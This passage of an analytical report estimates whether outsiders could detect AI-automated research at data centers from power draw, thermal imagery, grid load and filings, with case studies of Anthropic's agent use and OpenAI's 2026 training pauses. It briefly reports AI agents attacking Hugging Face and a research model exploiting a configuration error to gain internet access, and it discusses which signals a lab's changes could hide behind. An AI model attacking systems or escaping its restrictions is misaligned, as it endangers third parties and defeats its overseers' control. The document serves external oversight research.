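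Agents that replace human-run experiments can also raise a site's power draw slightly, because running the agents requires inference. If that inference takes up 5–20% of the research computing and draws 80% of rated power, compared with 71% for experiments, the site uses 2–7 MW more. The agents could have a larger effect by writing better code that keeps the chips busier. If all the experiments drew 80% of rated power, the increase would be 36 MW, although power-saving chip settings could cancel some of that.

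The measured idle draw hardly changes the estimated increase. An idle server drew about 12% of its rated power, so putting 15% of the chips to work on research from idle would still add about 90 MW. The main exception is spare serving chips that already have a model loaded. *The 1/W Law* puts their draw at 43% of the maximum, so raising it to the assumed 80% would add only 56 MW.

### How the daily curve changes

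Suppose a quarter of the serving chips, or 15% of all the chips at the site, are idle for eight hours each night. The table gives the site's power draw in megawatts, using the same assumed shares.

| Case | Day | Night | Nightly dip | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 740 | 665 | 75 | 715 |
| Agents replace human-run experiments | 740 | 665 | 75 | 715 |
| 30% of chips move from serving to research | 770 | 732 | 38 | 757 |
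| Chips that were idle at night do research | 740 | 755 | None | 745 |
| Lab adds 100 MW of IT power for research | 840 | 765 | 75 | 815 |

Moving chips from serving to research halves the nightly dip in power draw because only the chips still serving customers use less power at night. New hardware raises power draw by 100 MW at all hours without changing the size of the dip, as long as research keeps it busy day and night.

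In the example, running research on the idle chips at night removes the dip. The site draws slightly more power at night than by day, but only because the example assumes that research draws more than serving. With the measured values, the dip shrinks from about 102 MW to 12 MW. The 90 MW increase in night-time power lasts only eight hours, so it raises the daily average by 30 MW, and a monthly total would hide most of the signal.

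### What each source could resolve

The next table compares the four changes with the sources an observer might use. It assumes that the idle chips were idle day and night before the change, which makes that change as easy to detect as possible. The zone row assumes a typical error of 3% in predicting daily load, and the thermal row assumes a typical error of 15% per image. Both rows use a threshold of three standard deviations.

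| Source | Agents replace human-run experiments (2–7 MW) | Serving chips move to research (30 MW) | Idle chips put to work (90 MW) | New hardware (100 MW) | What could hide or imitate the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filings | No | No | No | Usually, months or years ahead | Projects that nobody builds, unnamed users |
| Optical images | No | No | No | Yes, if new cooling stands outside | New buildings for customers |
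| Thermal images | No | About 115 clear images | About 13 clear images | Yes, if a new building starts up | Wind, sunshine, cooling settings |
| Monthly consumption of the site | 1% or less | 4% change | 13% change | 14% change | Weather, customer demand |
| Hourly load of a 2.9 GW zone | Four years or more | 76 days | 9 days | 7 days | Heating, other large users, on-site power plants |
| Fast meter at the site | Too small to separate from other changes | Yes, but not its purpose | Yes, but not its purpose | Yes, but not its purpose | Other regular loads, customer demand |

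An outsider would normally have only filings, satellite images and the total electricity load of the grid zone. Consumption figures for single sites are usually confidential, and installing a fast meter requires access to the site.

How long a change in a site's power draw takes to stand out in zone load depends heavily on where the site is. A 1 GW site would account for up to a third of the load in a 2.9 GW zone, so its changes would be easy to see. In a 33.3 GW zone, the size of Louisiana and its neighbours, a 90 MW increase would take about three years to stand out. A 30 MW increase would take about 27 years, and the site's hardware would change several times in that period.

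New hardware is much easier to detect, but it does not always need a new building. About a quarter of the racks in the Horinger area were reportedly empty, and an operator with similar spare space could install more chips and cool them with its existing towers. A lab can also replace old chips with newer ones that do more computing per watt. This would raise the site's computing capacity without raising its power capacity, and the only visible sign might be delivery lorries.

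### Ordinary changes of the same size

Weather alone could hide the largest of the three changes on existing hardware. If overhead rises from 15% of IT power in winter to 30% in summer, a site with 592 MW of IT load draws about 90 MW more, the same increase as from putting 15% of its chips to work. An observer can correct for some of this using public temperature records, but would also need to know how the site's cooling system responds to temperature.

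Customer demand is harder to correct for because labs rarely publish it site by site. If higher demand raised the serving chips' utilisation from 60% to 80%, the simulations by Vercellino and colleagues imply that the example site would draw 78 MW more. A popular new product could cause that in a month, and so could sending customers' requests to this site instead of another.

New buildings cause a similar problem at sites that are still growing. At Abilene, estimated IT capacity rose from 103 MW in September 2025 to 824 MW in November 2026, an average of about 50 MW a month. An observer would have to know the load of each new building fairly accurately to attribute a further 30 MW to a change in workload.

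Operators also cut their power use when the grid is short of electricity, a practice called demand response. Data centers surveyed by the Electric Power Research Institute reported that they could reduce peak power by 10–30%, or 100–300 MW at a 1 GW site, according to CNA's *Explainer-Data centers' 'flexible' power usage could save the grid billions*. OpenAI's agreement for a planned 3.2 GW site in Georgia includes 1 GW of such flexibility, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand* notes that automated systems can reduce a data center's load in less than a minute.

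During a January 2024 storm that knocked power plants offline, Google reduced power demand at its Omaha data centers in a trial with the local utility, according to ITPro's *Google says it will pause AI data centers to help overloaded grids*. Google has since agreed with two other utilities to shift or reduce machine learning work at certain hours. An observer who saw such a drop in demand could easily mistake it for the end of a training run.

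### Anthropic's rise to 26%

Anthropic has published figures that allow a rough test of this. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March. "Leads" is the second-highest level on Epoch AI's scale and means that the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic rated the work from internal records, such as Slack messages, that outsiders cannot see.

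The company also disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, puts the number at more than 30,000. If each agent had a 1-kilowatt chip to itself, the agents would need about 65 MW, including servers, networks and overhead at a PUE of 1.25. Their actual power draw is probably much lower, because one set of chips can serve many agents at once and agents sometimes wait for code to finish. The 65 MW estimate leaves out the experiments the agents start.

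The increase of up to 65 MW would be spread over all the sites Anthropic uses for research. It might be noticeable at one small site, but much larger changes happened during the same months. According to Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 grew by about 630 MW between early April and mid-June 2026, and Anthropic was due to start using part of it in June. Someone who added up the power of every site linked to Anthropic would have seen a large increase, most of which could have been used to serve customers.

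A single automated research project can be almost invisible. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one in which agents worked for 800 cumulative hours and used about $18,000 of computing. If chips cost $5 an hour, that buys 3,600 chip-hours, or about 8 MWh at 1 kilowatt per chip with overhead. The 1 GW site in the example uses that much in about 40 seconds.

Anthropic's figures imply that AI-driven research used at most about half of the company's research computing in the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety received about 6% of all the computing for AI research that week, but about 12% of the computing for research that AI carried out. If AI-driven research had used more than half of the total, its safety work alone would have exceeded 6% of the total. This assumes that Anthropic measured both percentages in the same way.

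This limit would be useful for estimating power if Anthropic had also published its total research computing in megawatts or chip-hours. Without the total, half could mean 50 MW or 500 MW. Readers can learn more about how Anthropic divides its research computing from the two percentages than from any public power record, although the percentages cover only one week and outsiders cannot verify them.

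### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped part of its research on announced dates. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that, right after the attack, the company paused inference with its most advanced models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access.

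OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August, while OpenAI continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. Holding back a run that has not started causes no drop in power draw, so an observer would have to notice the absence of an increase they didn't know was planned.

The second pause is a better test because it covered more of the research loop. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference with these models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI's strongest models apparently did much less of its research. An outside power record that could reveal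 a loop should have had a good chance of revealing this interruption.

No published meter reading, grid analysis or satellite image seems to show either pause, or the growth of automated research at Anthropic. This is only weak evidence that the changes were invisible, because few people may have looked. Commercial thermal images from HotSat-2 were available throughout both pauses, and anyone can still compare the hourly load of ERCOT's Texas zones before, during and after them. The West zone, which includes OpenAI's Abilene site, would be the most interesting to check.

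Monitoring power draw or satellite images would not necessarily reveal a pause in training, because a lab can keep using the same chips for other work. A busy lab usually has other experiments waiting to run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training, evaluations, other research and work on customer products all continued during the August pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. This work also needed chips, though perhaps far fewer than the paused training.

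The new safety measures also used computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring needs roughly 20% as much as the inference it monitors. If that inference took up 10% of the chips at the example site, the monitoring would take up another 2% and draw about 16 MW.

A pause could even raise a site's power draw. Suppose the paused work had occupied 20% of the chips at the 1 GW site and drawn 65% of their maximum, the middle of the range for reinforcement learning in the Olmo 3 project. The result depends on what the lab does with the chips:

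| Use of the chips during the pause | Share of maximum power | Change at the site |
|---|---|---|
| They stay idle | 12% | −106 MW |
| They run small experiments | 72% | +14 MW |
| They serve customers | 80% | +30 MW |

Leaving the chips idle would also be expensive. At 1 kilowatt per chip, there would be about 92,000 of them, and at $5 an hour each, 11 idle days would cost about $120 million. OpenAI might still have accepted that cost for some of its chips, because security requirements prevented some jobs from moving. On 18 August it wrote that a significant number of workloads remained paused until it had moved them to more secure environments.

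Even a large drop would be hard to find in the data for a big grid. Over 11 days, a change must exceed about 79 MW to stand out in a 2.9 GW zone, 900 MW in a 33.3 GW zone and 2,470 MW in all of Texas. The six buildings that Oracle had delivered at Abilene by then had a capacity of about 865 MW, including cooling and other overhead. If OpenAI had shut down the entire site for the length of the pause, the change would not have stood out in the Texas total, though it might well have in the West zone.

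### What about idle chips and a flatter night?

The best reason to expect a research loop to be visible is that it could use chips that would otherwise sit idle. Once AI agents can do useful research at any hour, the lab has more reason to keep all its chips busy. The resulting 90 MW in the example is large enough to detect with a few weeks of good data, at least with a site meter or in a small grid zone.

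This requires the lab to have many idle chips. Busy chips draw less than their full rated power, so Epoch AI's estimate that sites typically consume 60–80% of capacity doesn't necessarily mean that many chips are idle. If busy chips draw 80% of their rated power and idle chips draw 20%, a site at 80% of capacity has no idle chips, while one at 60% has a third of its chips idle. The estimate is therefore consistent with an increase of anywhere from zero to 200 MW at the example site.

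A smaller nightly dip in power draw would be more specific evidence than a rise in the average. Comparing each night with the day before it would remove much of the effect of the season, new hardware and gradual growth in demand. If the dip disappeared within a few weeks while customers kept their usual hours, research or other work that can wait must have replaced the missing customer load.

In early 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was already serving customers from all its nodes, or servers, at busy times of day and moving some to research and training at night, according to a DeepSeek text reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. Over 24 hours that February, serving used up to 278 nodes and an average of 226.75, so on average about 18% of the peak number were free for other work. That is slightly more than the 15% of idle chips in the example.

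A lab that follows this practice already has a nearly flat power curve, so the curve would change little when agents take over the research. If another lab adopted the practice, its curve would flatten as much as if it had started a research loop, even if people had designed every experiment. More customers in other time zones, or customers' own agents working overnight, could also shrink the dip, so an observer would need separate evidence about traffic.

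Labs may also order new sites once automated research produces useful results. If better algorithms make each chip more productive, a lab has a stronger reason to buy more chips, and investors may be more willing to pay for them. New sites would require land purchases, grid requests and eventually cooling towers, which outsiders can observe far more easily than a change in the work on existing chips. If a lab suddenly ordered much more capacity than its customers seemed to need, outsiders would have good reason to ask what the extra capacity was for.

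Observers would have to separate orders for new capacity driven by a research loop from a boom already under way. The largest sites have been growing fast, and no one has shown that a research loop is responsible. Labs may also order capacity because they expect future research gains. And a lab can rent extra computing capacity without building a new site of its own, as Anthropic does at the Colossus sites.

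New buildings could also be a late sign of acceleration. At Abilene, about 16 months passed between land clearing and the opening of the first building. If progress on existing chips accelerated as much as Davidson and Houlden think likely, a lab that began building when the acceleration started could make several years' worth of progress before its first new building opened. Grid requests and permits would appear before the building, but in Texas the requests would join a long queue of projects, most of which will probably never come into use.
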